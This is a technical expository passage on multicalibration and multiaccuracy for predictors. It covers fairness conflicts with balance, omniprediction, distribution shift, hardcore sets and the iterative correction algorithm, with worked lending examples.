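With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, that is 0.02. In the example above, replacing each block of ten neighbouring predictions with their average reduces the swap error from 0.167 to about 0.02. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold also observe that the original algorithm already produces swap multicalibrated predictors, because it searches for a violating group at each value separately and stops only when it finds none.

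Surprisingly, the stronger notion is easier to measure. For a predictor with ten values, we can compute the swap error by searching $C$ for the worst test at each value, once for each sign, which takes 20 searches. For ordinary multicalibration, we must use the same test at all ten values, and the signs can follow any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general, even if it only needs to approximate the error and each search of $C$ is fast.

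### Overlapping groups and their intersections

Let two attributes, $A$ and $B$, divide the borrowers into four equal cells:

| Cell | True repayment rate | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $A$, not $B$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $B$, not $A$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Half of the people with attribute $A$ repay, and so do half of those without it. The same holds for $B$. The constant prediction 0.5 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for $A$, $B$ and their complements, even in the swap version, yet it is wrong by 0.3 in every cell. Each cell is the overlap of two groups in $C$, so multicalibration for the groups in $C$ does not guarantee calibration on their overlaps.

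Multicalibration still rules out many predictors that multiaccuracy allows. For these tests, one multiaccurate predictor assigns a probability of 1 to the cells where 20 percent repay and 0 to the cells where 80 percent do. Among predictors that are constant on each cell, only the flat 0.5 and the true rates are exactly multicalibrated. A multicalibrated predictor can miss a real difference between people, but it can't predict a false one that the tests would detect.

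Adding the group "$A$ and $B$" to $C$ gives the flat prediction an error of $0.25 \cdot 0.3 = 0.075$. The other three cells are differences of groups now in $C$, so among predictors that are constant on each cell, only the true rates remain exactly multicalibrated. But a violation can still be hidden in groups defined by more conditions. If the repayment rate depends on whether a borrower has an odd or even number of $k$ attributes, and all combinations are equally common, then 0.5 is right for every group defined by fewer than $k$ of them. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 19,800 groups defined by two conditions and about 63 million defined by four.

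*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) describes the same pattern for yes-or-no decisions. In the version in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), people are blue or green and male or female, and a classifier accepts only blue men and green women. It treats both colours alike and both sexes alike, but rejects every green man and every blue woman. Both papers also address this by checking a very large collection of subgroups, but they equalize acceptance or error rates instead of calibrating predictions.

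### Equal error rates

As a fairness standard, multicalibration protects every group that the class of tests can pick out, without anyone having to name those groups beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count this as a side benefit, because singling out groups by sensitive attributes can be illegal.

Many people would judge a predictor by its mistakes instead. Among borrowers who would in fact repay, did members of one group receive lower predictions than members of another? The requirement that they should not, together with the matching requirement for those who default, is called balance. It conflicts with calibration. Let $\mu$ be the share of a group that has the outcome, $m_1$ the average prediction among those who have it, and $m_0$ the average among those who do not. If the predictor is right on average over the group, then

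$$\mu\, m_1 + (1 - \mu)\, m_0 = \mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu = \frac{m_0}{1 - m_1 + m_0}$$

unless $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$, which would mean perfect prediction. Two groups with the same $m_1$ and $m_0$ must therefore have the same $\mu$. If their repayment rates differ and nobody can predict perfectly, balance has to fail. The argument uses only average accuracy, so multiaccuracy is enough to cause the conflict.

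Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with a deliberately artificial example. A year ahead, a forecaster predicts a 0.8 probability of rain for each of ten winter days in city A and 0.2 for the same days in city B. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecast could hardly have been better, but it violates balance because, on the days that turned out sunny, the predicted probability of rain was 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The mayor of A might complain that her sunny days were just as sunny as B's, but nobody could tell a year ahead which days those would be, and A really was the rainier city.

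The true probabilities fail the balance test here. Amit, Reingold and Rothblum (2025), in *Accuracy vs. Accuracy*, stress that this is common, and that forcing error rates to match can harm the people it is meant to help, since wrong predictions also hurt patients and borrowers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A testing company would not help its Ashkenazi clients by lowering their predicted risks to equalize error rates. It shouldn't rely on ancestry alone either, and multicalibration pushes it to learn who is at risk within each population.

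Supporters of balance can reply that they depart from the true probabilities on purpose. If a group repays less often because of past discrimination, a lender may have good reason to favour its members. Amit and colleagues accept that affirmative action can require standards that conflict with $p^*$. The rain example doesn't answer this argument, because no one wronged city A. It shows only that unequal error rates are poor evidence of a badly made predictor. It may also be possible to pursue both aims in turn. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest first learning a multicalibrated predictor and then applying a correction to it, though they leave the details to further research.

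### Unfair outcomes and missing information

Multicalibration judges predictions against the recorded outcomes, even if those outcomes were produced unfairly. If a lender wrote off loans in one district after a single missed payment, and elsewhere after three, the district's recorded repayment rate would be lower for the same behaviour. A multicalibrated predictor would reproduce that gap in every subgroup. No check on predictions, outcomes and features alone can detect this, because the unfairness lies in how the outcomes came about. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call unfair data the most important omission from their approach, and say they are not offering a general-purpose definition of fairness.

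The features can also be too poor to identify the qualified. If they record only membership in the disadvantaged group, a flat prediction at the group's repayment rate equals $p^*$. Amit and colleagues describe what this kind of uncertainty does to decisions. Half of a group repaid, and no efficiently learnable pattern separates those who did from those who did not. At least three situations fit the evidence:

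| True probabilities in the group | Share that a cutoff of 0.95 would approve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 |
| 1 for half, 0 for half | one half |
| 0.75 for two thirds, 0 for one third | 0 |

A calibrated predictor gives everyone 0.5, so the lender approves nobody. This is a serious injustice in the second situation and no injustice in the others. Training data that include expert rankings or risk estimates as well as outcomes would help. Amit and colleagues show how to use such data to learn predictors under which each group gets roughly the approval rate it would get under the true probabilities. For general decision rules, though, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee both this and calibration, even for a single group.

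Sometimes the missing feature is group membership, as when a lender doesn't record race. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows that estimating membership from other features can still give meaningful guarantees for the true groups.

### The choice of groups

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, rejects the common explanation that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for members of different groups. Everyone belongs to many groups, and unless the predictor is perfect, a score that is calibrated in some of them will be miscalibrated in others, since the people on whom it errs also form a group. In the table of four cells, a score of 0.5 is right for people with attribute $A$ and for people with attribute $B$, but only 20 percent of those with both repay. We have to choose a group before we can say what the score means for someone with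 both. Hu argues that defenders of calibration make this choice without justifying it.

This is the reference class problem, an old difficulty in probability theory. In a well-known puzzle, only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid, including nine of the 10 boy scouts and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if we count him as an attendee, 10 percent as a scout and 33 percent as a Canadian.

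Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, concede that data cannot settle Alfred's case, but argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. Suppose two models are both accurate on average on every group in $C$ but differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for a sizeable share of the population. These people form two sets, those for whom the first model's prediction is higher and those for whom it is lower, and at least one set is large. On that set the models' average predictions differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the observed rate can be within $\varepsilon/2$ of at most one of them. Data on this new group can therefore show that a model is wrong, and correcting the model there makes it more accurate.

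This is a good answer to the worry that equally well-supported models could treat large numbers of people very differently. It doesn't defend the claim that Hu disputes, which is about what a score means for one person. Enlarging $C$ reduces such doubts, but with limited data some groups will always be too small to check.

Researchers also disagree about what should qualify a group for protection. Instead of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' computational criterion, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes selecting groups in which membership is likely to cause an unjust inequality, and requires at least a weak causal link. This would keep attention on groups with a moral claim, but it requires knowing the causes in advance and could leave out groups nobody had thought of, such as the creditworthy residents of a district. Engineers may find it hard to choose groups even without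 a causal requirement. *MCGrad* (2025), which reports on multicalibration in industrial systems, found that many could not say which groups to protect and had no guidelines for deciding. It concludes that industry will adopt a method only if users don't have to choose the groups themselves.

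## What the guarantees give to someone who uses the predictions

A test that defines a group in $C$ can also be used as a decision rule. For example, a lender could approve everyone with a steady income and no earlier default. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration then describe how well someone who acts on $p$ does compared with the best rule in $C$.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a lender wants to guess who will repay and minds both kinds of mistake equally. It has a predictor $p$ that satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, and it guesses "yes" when $p(x) \ge 1/2$ and "no" otherwise. Write this rule as $\mathrm{sign}(2p(x) - 1)$, with values $+1$ and $-1$. If there are no errors at all and every test has values between $-1$ and $1$, then for every $c$ in $C$

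$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)(2y-1)] = \mathbb{E}[c(x)(2p(x)-1)] \le \mathbb{E}\,|2p(x)-1| = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(2p(x)-1)(2y-1)].$$

The left side is the correlation of $c$ with the outcomes, and the right side is the correlation of the lender's rule with the outcomes. So the lender's rule does at least as well as the best rule in $C$, as agnostic learning requires.

The first equality holds because its two sides differ by $2\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y - p(x))]$, which multiaccuracy makes zero. The inequality only requires $|c(x)| \le 1$. The last equality comes from calibration. Among people who receive the value $v$, the sign is the same for everyone and the average of $2y - 1$ is $2v - 1$, so we can replace $y$ with $p(x)$ and get $|2p(x) - 1|$.

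If the multiaccuracy error and the expected calibration error are each at most $\varepsilon$, the first and last steps cost at most $2\varepsilon$ each. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta and colleagues therefore get a correlation within $4\varepsilon$ of the best in $C$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the lender's error rate is at most two percentage points above that of the best rule. (If we measure multiaccuracy with 0/1 tests, switching to $\pm 1$ can triple that error, and the total becomes $8\varepsilon$.)

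Their proof also shows why combining calibration with multiaccuracy works. A calibrated predictor beats random guessing to the extent that its predictions differ from 1/2, but calibration doesn't require them to differ. If half of all borrowers repay, predicting 1/2 for everyone is calibrated but no better than random guessing. Multiaccuracy rules this out whenever some test correlates with the outcomes, because the predictions must then correlate with that test too. Without calibration, a multiaccurate predictor may be no better than random guessing even when some test has correlation 1/2 with the outcomes.

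The argument needs only that $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(2p(x)-1)(y - p(x))]$ be small. This is a much weaker condition than calibration, and it holds if the predictions are right on average among the people above the cutoff and among those below it.

### One predictor for many losses

Most lenders consider one mistake worse than the other, and two users of the same predictor may weigh them differently. A loss function $\ell(y, t)$ measures how bad it is to take action $t$ when the outcome is $y$. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) asked whether one predictor could serve a family of loss functions, including some that nobody had thought of when it was trained.

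The usual approach is to train a separate rule for each loss, and a rule trained for one loss often can't be converted into a rule for another. In one of their examples, each record consists of two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 1, and the true probability of repayment is $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$. A lender with a cutoff of 0.5 should approve people with $x_1 \ge x_2$, so it can use the score $x_1 - x_2$ and approve anyone who scores at least 0. A lender with a cutoff of 0.8 should approve people with $x_1 \ge 4x_2$, and no cutoff on the first lender's score selects exactly those people. Someone with the record $(1, 0.5)$ scores higher than someone with $(0.5, 0.1)$, but their probability of repayment is lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.83.

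A user who knew the true probability would have no such trouble. If that probability is $v$, the best action is

$$k_\ell(v) = \arg\min_t \bigl[\,v\,\ell(1, t) + (1 - v)\,\ell(0, t)\,\bigr],$$

which depends on the loss but not on any data. For squared loss, $k_\ell(v) = v$. An omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class $C$ is a predictor that we can use in the same way, as if its outputs were the true probabilities, and still compete with $C$. For every $\ell$ in the family,

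$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, k_\ell(p(x)))] \le \min_{c \in C} \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, c(x))] + \varepsilon.$$

The best $c$ may be different for each loss, while $p$ stays the same.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibration is enough for omniprediction over all losses that are convex in $t$ and Lipschitz, meaning that the loss changes by at most a constant $B$ per unit of $t$. These include squared, absolute and logistic loss, and losses that weight the two kinds of mistake differently. If $p$ is multicalibrated with error $\varepsilon$ in the sum form, and each predicted value equals the share of its level set that has the outcome, then $p$ is an omnipredictor with error $2B\varepsilon$.

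To see why, fix a level set with value $v$ and a competing rule $c$.

1. Within the level set, $c$ may recommend many different actions. Replace them with two: the average of $c$ among people who repaid, and its average among those who defaulted. By convexity this cannot raise the expected loss. No real rule could act this way, since it would have to know the outcome, but we only need a lower bound on the loss of $c$.
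2. Multicalibration makes $c$ nearly uncorrelated with the outcome inside the level set, so the two averages nearly coincide. Replace both with the overall average of $c$ in the level set. Because the loss is Lipschitz, this costs at most $2B\varepsilon$ over all the level sets together.
3. The competitor now takes a single action throughout the level set. The best single action for people of whom a share $v$ has the outcome is $k_\ell(v)$, and that is the action the user takes.

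Here is a case with two users. The predictor below is calibrated both among the borrowers with a steady income and among those without one:

| Predicted probability | With steady income | Without steady income | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 108 of 120 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 80 | 96 of 160 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 100 | 24 of 120 |

A bank loses 4 units when it approves someone who defaults and 1 unit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. A public loan scheme loses 1 unit either way. At probability $v$, approving costs the bank $4(1 - v)$ and refusing costs it $v$, so it should approve at 0.8 and above. By the same reasoning, the scheme's cutoff is 0.5. Suppose $C$ contains three rules: approve everyone, refuse everyone, and approve those with a steady income. The total losses are:

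| Rule | Loss to the bank | Loss to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Own cutoff applied to $p$ | 168 | 100 |
| Approve those with steady income | 318 | 144 |
| Refuse everyone | 228 | 228 |
| Approve everyone | 688 | 172 |

The best rule in $C$ for the bank is to refuse everyone, and the best for the scheme is to decide by income. Both users do better by applying their own cutoffs to the same predictor, and neither had to look at outcomes to choose a cutoff.

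The theorem also extends to weighted sums of rules in $C$. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $W$, the error grows to $2BW\varepsilon$. If $p$ is multicalibrated for every product of a subgroup test and a decision rule, the theorem also holds within subgroups. The user then does nearly as well in each subgroup as the rule that is best for that subgroup alone, though the error grows as the subgroup shrinks. This is useful when a single rule for the whole population would serve the majority at a minority's expense.

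Gopalan and colleagues also show that the guarantee can fail if the competitors can apply cutoffs to the tests in $C$. Suppose half of a population repays, and a real-valued test $c$ is 0 for everyone who defaults, 0.25 for four fifths of those who repay, and $-1$ for the remaining fifth. The average of $c$ is 0 in both groups, so $c$ is uncorrelated with the outcome and predicting 1/2 for everyone is multicalibrated. Yet approving only people with $c(x) \ge 0.1$ is right 90 percent of the time. A loss function that applied this cutoff would not be convex, so the example also shows why the theorem requires convexity.

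### Forecasting the losses

The bank in the example can also predict how much it will lose. It expects 12 of the 120 people it approves to default, for a loss of 48. It expects that 120 of the people it refuses would have repaid, which adds a loss of 120. The predicted total of 168 matches the actual loss. The bank could forecast the losses of the other three rules just as well from the predictions alone.

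In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and colleagues turn this property into a requirement. Recall the simulated outcome $\tilde{y}$, which is 1 with probability $p(x)$. For a loss $\ell$ and a rule $c$, let

$$u(x, y) = \ell(y, c(x)) - \ell(y, k_\ell(p(x)))$$

be the amount by which the loss from following $c$ exceeds the loss from acting on $p$. A predictor satisfies loss outcome indistinguishability if

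$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[u(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[u(x, \tilde{y})]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \ell \text{ in the family and every } c \in C.$$

This implies omniprediction. In the simulated population $p$ is the true probability, so $k_\ell(p(x))$ is the best possible action and $\mathbb{E}[u(x, \tilde{y})]$ cannot be negative. The average over real outcomes is within $\varepsilon$ of this value, so the expected loss from acting on $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than from following $c$.

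The requirement follows from two simpler ones, which concern the two terms of $u$ separately. As with the distinguishers earlier, only the gap between the two outcomes matters when we replace real outcomes with simulated ones. For a loss, that gap is

$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \ell(1, t) - \ell(0, t).$$

The user's own average loss therefore changes by the absolute value of $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell(k_\ell(p(x)))(y - p(x))]$. The weight $\Delta_\ell(k_\ell(p(x)))$ depends only on the prediction, so a calibrated predictor keeps this change small. The average loss of a rival rule $c$ changes by $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell(c(x))(y - p(x))]$, which is the multiaccuracy error on the test $\Delta_\ell(c(x))$. Decision outcome indistinguishability requires the first change to be small, and hypothesis outcome indistinguishability requires the same of the second. If they hold with errors $\beta$ and $\beta'$,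 loss outcome indistinguishability holds with error $\beta + \beta'$.

For the bank, $\Delta_\ell$ is $-4$ when it approves and $1$ when it refuses. The bank can predict its own losses if $p$ is right on average among people with predictions above 0.8 and among those with predictions below. For a rival rule with $c(x) = 1$ for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", the test is $1 - 5c(x)$, so multiaccuracy for $C$ and the constant function is enough to make the rule's losses predictable. For squared and logistic loss, $\Delta_\ell(t)$ is again a constant plus a multiple of $t$. Gopalan and colleagues therefore get a stronger guarantee than omniprediction for these losses from calibrated multiaccuracy, which is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy.

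This argument doesn't require convexity, so this later form of the theorem also covers non-convex losses, as Dwork and colleagues point out. For such losses, however, the tests $\Delta_\ell(c(x))$ may lie well outside $C$, and whoever trains the predictor has to include them.

A predictor can compete with $C$ without doing very well. In the two districts from the previous section, the predictor gave 0.3 and 0.7 in both and was calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. Suppose a default costs 3 and a wrongful refusal costs 1, so the cutoff for approval is 0.75. A lender using that predictor refuses all 400 borrowers and loses 200, the same as under the best rule based on district alone. With the multicalibrated predictor, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 in one district and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, the lender approves 100 borrowers and loses 180.

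### Good decisions from predictions that are wrong on average

All of these results derive a guarantee for decisions from a guarantee for groups. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (October 2026), Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues ask, conversely, whether an omnipredictor must be multicalibrated, or at least multiaccurate. They prove that it does not even have to be right on average over the whole population.

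Their proof uses the fact that if $q$ is an omnipredictor and, for every individual, $r(x)$ lies between $q(x)$ and the true probability $p^*(x)$, then $r$ is also an omnipredictor with the same error. For decisions made with a cutoff, this is because moving the prediction from $q(x)$ to $r(x)$ changes the decision only if the cutoff lies between them, and the new decision is then the right one for $p^*(x)$.

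For a general loss, each action's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the true probability. The lowest achievable loss at each probability forms a concave curve $h$, and the line for the action $k_\ell(v)$ touches this curve at $v$. The line's height at $p^*$ is the expected loss of someone who acts on $v$ when the true probability is $p^*$. This loss never increases as $v$ moves towards $p^*$.

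Now return to the case where repayment depends on whether a borrower has an odd or even number of $k$ attributes, and suppose that exactly those with an odd number repay. If each test in $C$ looks at a single attribute, the flat prediction $q = 1/2$ is perfectly multicalibrated, and so it is an omnipredictor for convex Lipschitz losses. Define $r$ as follows:

| "Yes" attributes | Share of population | $p^*$ | $q$ | $r$ |
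|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Even number | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Since $r$ lies between $q$ and $p^*$, it is an omnipredictor too. But its average is 3/4, while only half of the population repays.

The construction works whenever some yes-or-no function is nearly uncorrelated with every test in $C$, a mild condition for a class of limited complexity. If that function determines the outcomes, then $q = 1/2$ is off by 1/2 for everyone. Either the overestimates or the underestimates account for at least half of this error. Let $r$ equal $q$ for the people on that side and $p^*$ for everyone else. The errors then no longer cancel, and the overall average of $r$ is off by at least 1/4. Computing $r$ efficiently requires an efficient algorithm for the yes-or-no function, and that algorithm has to be more powerful than the tests in $C$.

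For making decisions, $r$ is better than $q$. A lender with a cutoff of 0.8 that acts on $r$ approves all the repayers and nobody else. But its forecast of losses will be wrong, because it expects that half of the people it rejects would have repaid, when none of them would have.

Loss outcome indistinguishability rules out this kind of mistake, and Casacuberta and colleagues show that it does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. They assume that the loss has a neutral action, whose loss is the same whatever the outcome, and that, for each action, $C$ includes the rule that always takes it. For squared loss, the neutral action is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4 either way. When the user is compared with the rule that always takes the neutral action, that rule's loss is the same under real and simulated outcomes, so any change in the difference $u$ comes from the user's loss. The user's loss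 therefore changes by at most $\varepsilon$, which is the calibration part. For any other rule $c$, the loss equals $u$ plus the user's loss. Each changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so the loss of $c$ changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, which gives the multiaccuracy part.

Calibration follows only for the weights $\Delta_\ell(k_\ell(p(x)))$ that come from the losses in the family. For the bank, this guarantees accuracy on each side of 0.8, but not within narrower ranges. Most known algorithms for omniprediction are designed to achieve loss outcome indistinguishability, which requires accuracy that good decisions alone don't, so less demanding algorithms may exist.

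One version of omniprediction, called swap omniprediction, does require multicalibration. An opponent may choose a different loss and a different rival rule at each predicted value, and the user must still do almost as well. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold proved that this is equivalent to swap multicalibration. The predictor $r$ above is not a swap omnipredictor if $C$ contains the constant rules. Under squared loss, the opponent can choose 0 for everyone whose prediction is 0.5 and have no loss on them, while the user loses 0.25 on each. The user's average loss over the population is then 0.125 higher than the opponent's.

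### When the population changes

A lender trains its predictor on past applicants and uses it on new ones, who may be a different mix of people. Suppose first that only the mix has changed, so that each individual's true probability $p^*(x)$ is the same as before. Let $w(x)$ be the ratio of how common the record $x$ is in the new population to how common it was in the old one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y - p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)(y - p(x))].$$

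The right side is the multiaccuracy error on the test $w$. If $w$ is a weighted sum of tests in $C$, and the absolute values of the weights add up to $B$, then the average prediction in the new population is off by at most $B\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose young renters go from 10 percent of applicants to 30 percent. Then $w$ is 3 for young renters and $7/9$ for everyone else, so $w$ equals $7/9$ times the constant test plus $20/9$ times the test for young renters. These coefficients add up to 3, so the average prediction on the new population is off by at most $3\varepsilon$. If $p$ is multicalibrated, the same argument applies at each predicted value, and $p$ stays calibrated on the new population with an error of at most $3\varepsilon$.

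The usual remedy is to reweight the old data to resemble the new population and then refit, which requires knowing the new population in advance. With multicalibration, the lender trains once, and the guarantee covers every change of mix that $C$ can express. Kim and colleagues (2022) developed this approach, and Casacuberta and colleagues list it among the consequences of multicalibration. It requires that the old data contain every type of person who appears later and that $p^*$ stay the same, which it would not if a recession made everyone less likely to repay.

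Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, studies the harder case in which the outcomes may change as well. The learner has labelled examples from the old population but only unlabelled records from the new one. Let $h$ be a yes-or-no rule that may use randomness, and write outcomes and rules with the values $\pm 1$. Its shift multiaccuracy error is

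$$\max_{c \in C} \Bigl( \Pr_{\text{new}}[h(x) \ne c(x)] - \Pr_{\text{old}}[y \ne c(x)] \Bigr).$$

When this error is small, $h$ disagrees with each $c$ on the new population at most slightly more often than $c$ was wrong on the old one. If the two populations are the same and $h$ outputs "yes" with probability $p(x)$, the expression in brackets equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y - (2p(x) - 1))]$. With outcomes written as 0 and 1 again, this is $\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y - p(x))]$, the ordinary multiaccuracy error on $c$. The definition uses no outcomes from the new population, so a learner can try to reduce the error directly.

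To bound the error rate of $h$ on the new population, choose the rule $c$ in $C$ whose error rates on the old and new populations have the smallest sum, and call that sum $J$. Whenever $h$ is wrong about a new applicant, either $c$ is wrong too or $h$ disagrees with $c$. The disagreements are at most as frequent as the old errors of $c$, plus the shift multiaccuracy error. Hence

$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[y \ne h(x)] \le J + \text{shift multiaccuracy error}.$$

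Stavropoulos also shows that the last term is at most the multiaccuracy error of $h$ on the old population plus a discrepancy. This discrepancy is the largest increase in disagreement between $h$ and any $c$ from old records to new ones.

Standard bounds also contain $J$ and the discrepancy, but they add the best rule's error rate on the old population. Suppose the same rule is best on both populations, with an error rate of 10 percent on old applicants and 12 percent on new ones, so $J$ is 22 points. If the discrepancy is 3 points, the standard bound is $10 + 22 + 3 = 35$ percent. With a multiaccurate $h$, the bound falls to about 25 percent.

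Even so, no user can compute the improved bound in full, because $J$ depends on outcomes in the new population. Estimating the discrepancy can also be computationally intractable, even for simple classes. When the population has not changed, a randomized $h$ may be a poor choice. Suppose every applicant has a 90 percent chance of repaying. Always guessing "yes" is wrong 10 percent of the time, while an $h$ that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 is wrong 18 percent of the time, because its answers are as random as the outcomes.

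### Hardcore sets

The two guarantees are also used in complexity theory, where the outcome is the value of a fixed yes-or-no function $g$ that is somewhat hard to compute. If every rule built from a moderate number of tests in $C$ gets $g$ wrong on at least a share $\delta$ of inputs, Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma gives a weighted set of inputs on which no test in $C$ can predict $g$ noticeably better than a coin flip. The set's density, which is its average weight, can be at most $2\delta$ in general, because guessing is wrong on half of the set. Trevisan and colleagues obtained such a set from a multiaccurate predictor $p$ for $g$ by giving each input the weight $|g(x) - p(x)|$, but this guarantees a density of only $\delta$. Casacuberta and colleagues reach $2\delta$ by dividing that weight by $\max(p(x), 1 - p(x))$ and requiring $p$ to be calibrated and to satisfy a correspondingly weighted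 form of multiaccuracy. Calibration ensures the higher density, and weighted multiaccuracy ensures that $g$ is hard to predict on the set. For example, in a level set with value 0.2, the fifth of inputs with $g(x) = 1$ get full weight and the rest get weight 1/4. The two groups then have equal total weight, and the density there is 0.4, compared with 0.32 under the original weights. An earlier proof also reached $2\delta$, using multicalibration, but it had to assume that $g$ is hard for rules combining on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^{12}\delta^6)$ tests, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted advantage over guessing. The new proof needs only about $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$.

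## The correction algorithm that builds such predictors

To build multiaccurate and multicalibrated predictors, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from a crude predictor, look for a group on which it is wrong, shift that group's predictions by the size of the error, and repeat. The multiaccuracy version goes back to Trevisan and colleagues' first proof of the regularity lemma.

### Correcting whole groups

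Here we measure errors within each group, as the original definitions do. The gap on a group $S$ is

$$\delta_S = \mathbb{E}[y - p(x) \mid x \in S],$$

which is positive when the predictions for $S$ are too low on average. We want no gap larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, and every group in $C$ holds at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set $p(x) = 1/2$ for everyone.
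2. Search $C$ for a group $S$ with $|\delta_S| > \varepsilon$.
3. If there is one, add $\delta_S$ to the prediction of every member of $S$, clip the results to the range from 0 to 1, and go back to step 2.
4. If there is none, output $p$.

When the algorithm stops, its output is multiaccurate, because step 2 has just checked every group. It is less obvious that the algorithm ever stops, because the groups overlap and correcting one can create a violation in another.

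Consider a population in which two yes-or-no attributes, $A$ and $B$, define four equal cells. Write A1B0 for the people who have $A$ but not $B$, and so on. The true probabilities in A0B0, A0B1, A1B0 and A1B1 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Let $C$ contain three groups: everyone, the people with $A$, and the people with $B$. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, one possible run looks like this:

| Group corrected | Shift | A0B0 | A0B1 | A1B0 | A1B1 | Mean squared distance to $p^*$ |
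|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| People with $A$ | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Everyone | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| People with $A$ | +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.015 |
| People with $B$ | +0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.01375 |
| Everyone | −0.075 | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.0081 |
| People with $B$ | +0.075 | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.0053 |

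The first correction brings the average for people with $A$ to the correct value, 0.7. The second corrects the average for the whole population but lowers the average for people with $A$ to 0.6. The third corrects the people with $A$ again, which raises the population average to 0.55. That is too high, and the fourth correction raises it further, to 0.575. After six corrections, the remaining gaps are 0.0375 for everyone, 0.0125 for people with $A$ and zero for people with $B$, and the algorithm stops.

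The gaps go up and down, but the last column only falls. Each drop equals the square of the gap times the group's share of the population. For the first correction this is $0.2^2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.02$, and for the second $0.1^2 \cdot 1 = 0.01$.

### Why the corrections must come to an end

The same thing happens for any population and any class of groups. Suppose we correct a group $S$ with gap $\delta$. Since outcomes average out to $p^*$, the average of $p^*(x) - p(x)$ over $S$ is also $\delta$. After the shift, the mean squared distance within $S$ is

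$$\mathbb{E}[(p^* - p - \delta)^2 \mid S] = \mathbb{E}[(p^* - p)^2 \mid S] - 2\delta \cdot \delta + \delta^2 = \mathbb{E}[(p^* - p)^2 \mid S] - \delta^2.$$

Predictions outside $S$ do not change, so the distance over the whole population falls by $\delta^2 \cdot \Pr[x \in S]$. Clipping cannot increase this distance, because $p^*$ lies between 0 and 1. For example, moving a prediction of 1.1 down to 1 brings it closer to every number in that range.

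The algorithm corrects a group only if its gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the group holds at least a share $\gamma$, so each correction lowers the distance by more than $\varepsilon^2\gamma$. At the start every prediction is 1/2, so no one's prediction is off by more than 1/2 and the mean squared distance is at most 1/4. It can never fall below zero. The number of corrections is therefore less than

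$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2\gamma}.$$

For a lender that wants gaps of at most 0.02 on every group with at least 5 percent of applicants, this limit is 12,500 corrections. In the run above, the distance started at 0.05 and every group held at least half of the population, so the same argument gives a limit of 62 corrections, and the run needed only six.

The bound does not depend on the number of groups in $C$. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues point out in the published version of *Multicalibration* (2018) that this holds even when $C$ is exponentially large. The argument tracks the predictor's overall distance to $p^*$ rather than its error on each group. A correction may make the predictions worse for many other groups, but the distance already includes that harm and still decreases.

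Nobody can compute this distance, because nobody knows $p^*$, but the algorithm doesn't need it. A user can track the algorithm's progress with the squared error against the actual outcomes, which equals the distance plus the part due to chance. In the example that part is 0.2, so the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.23, 0.22, 0.215 and so on, and can't go below 0.2.

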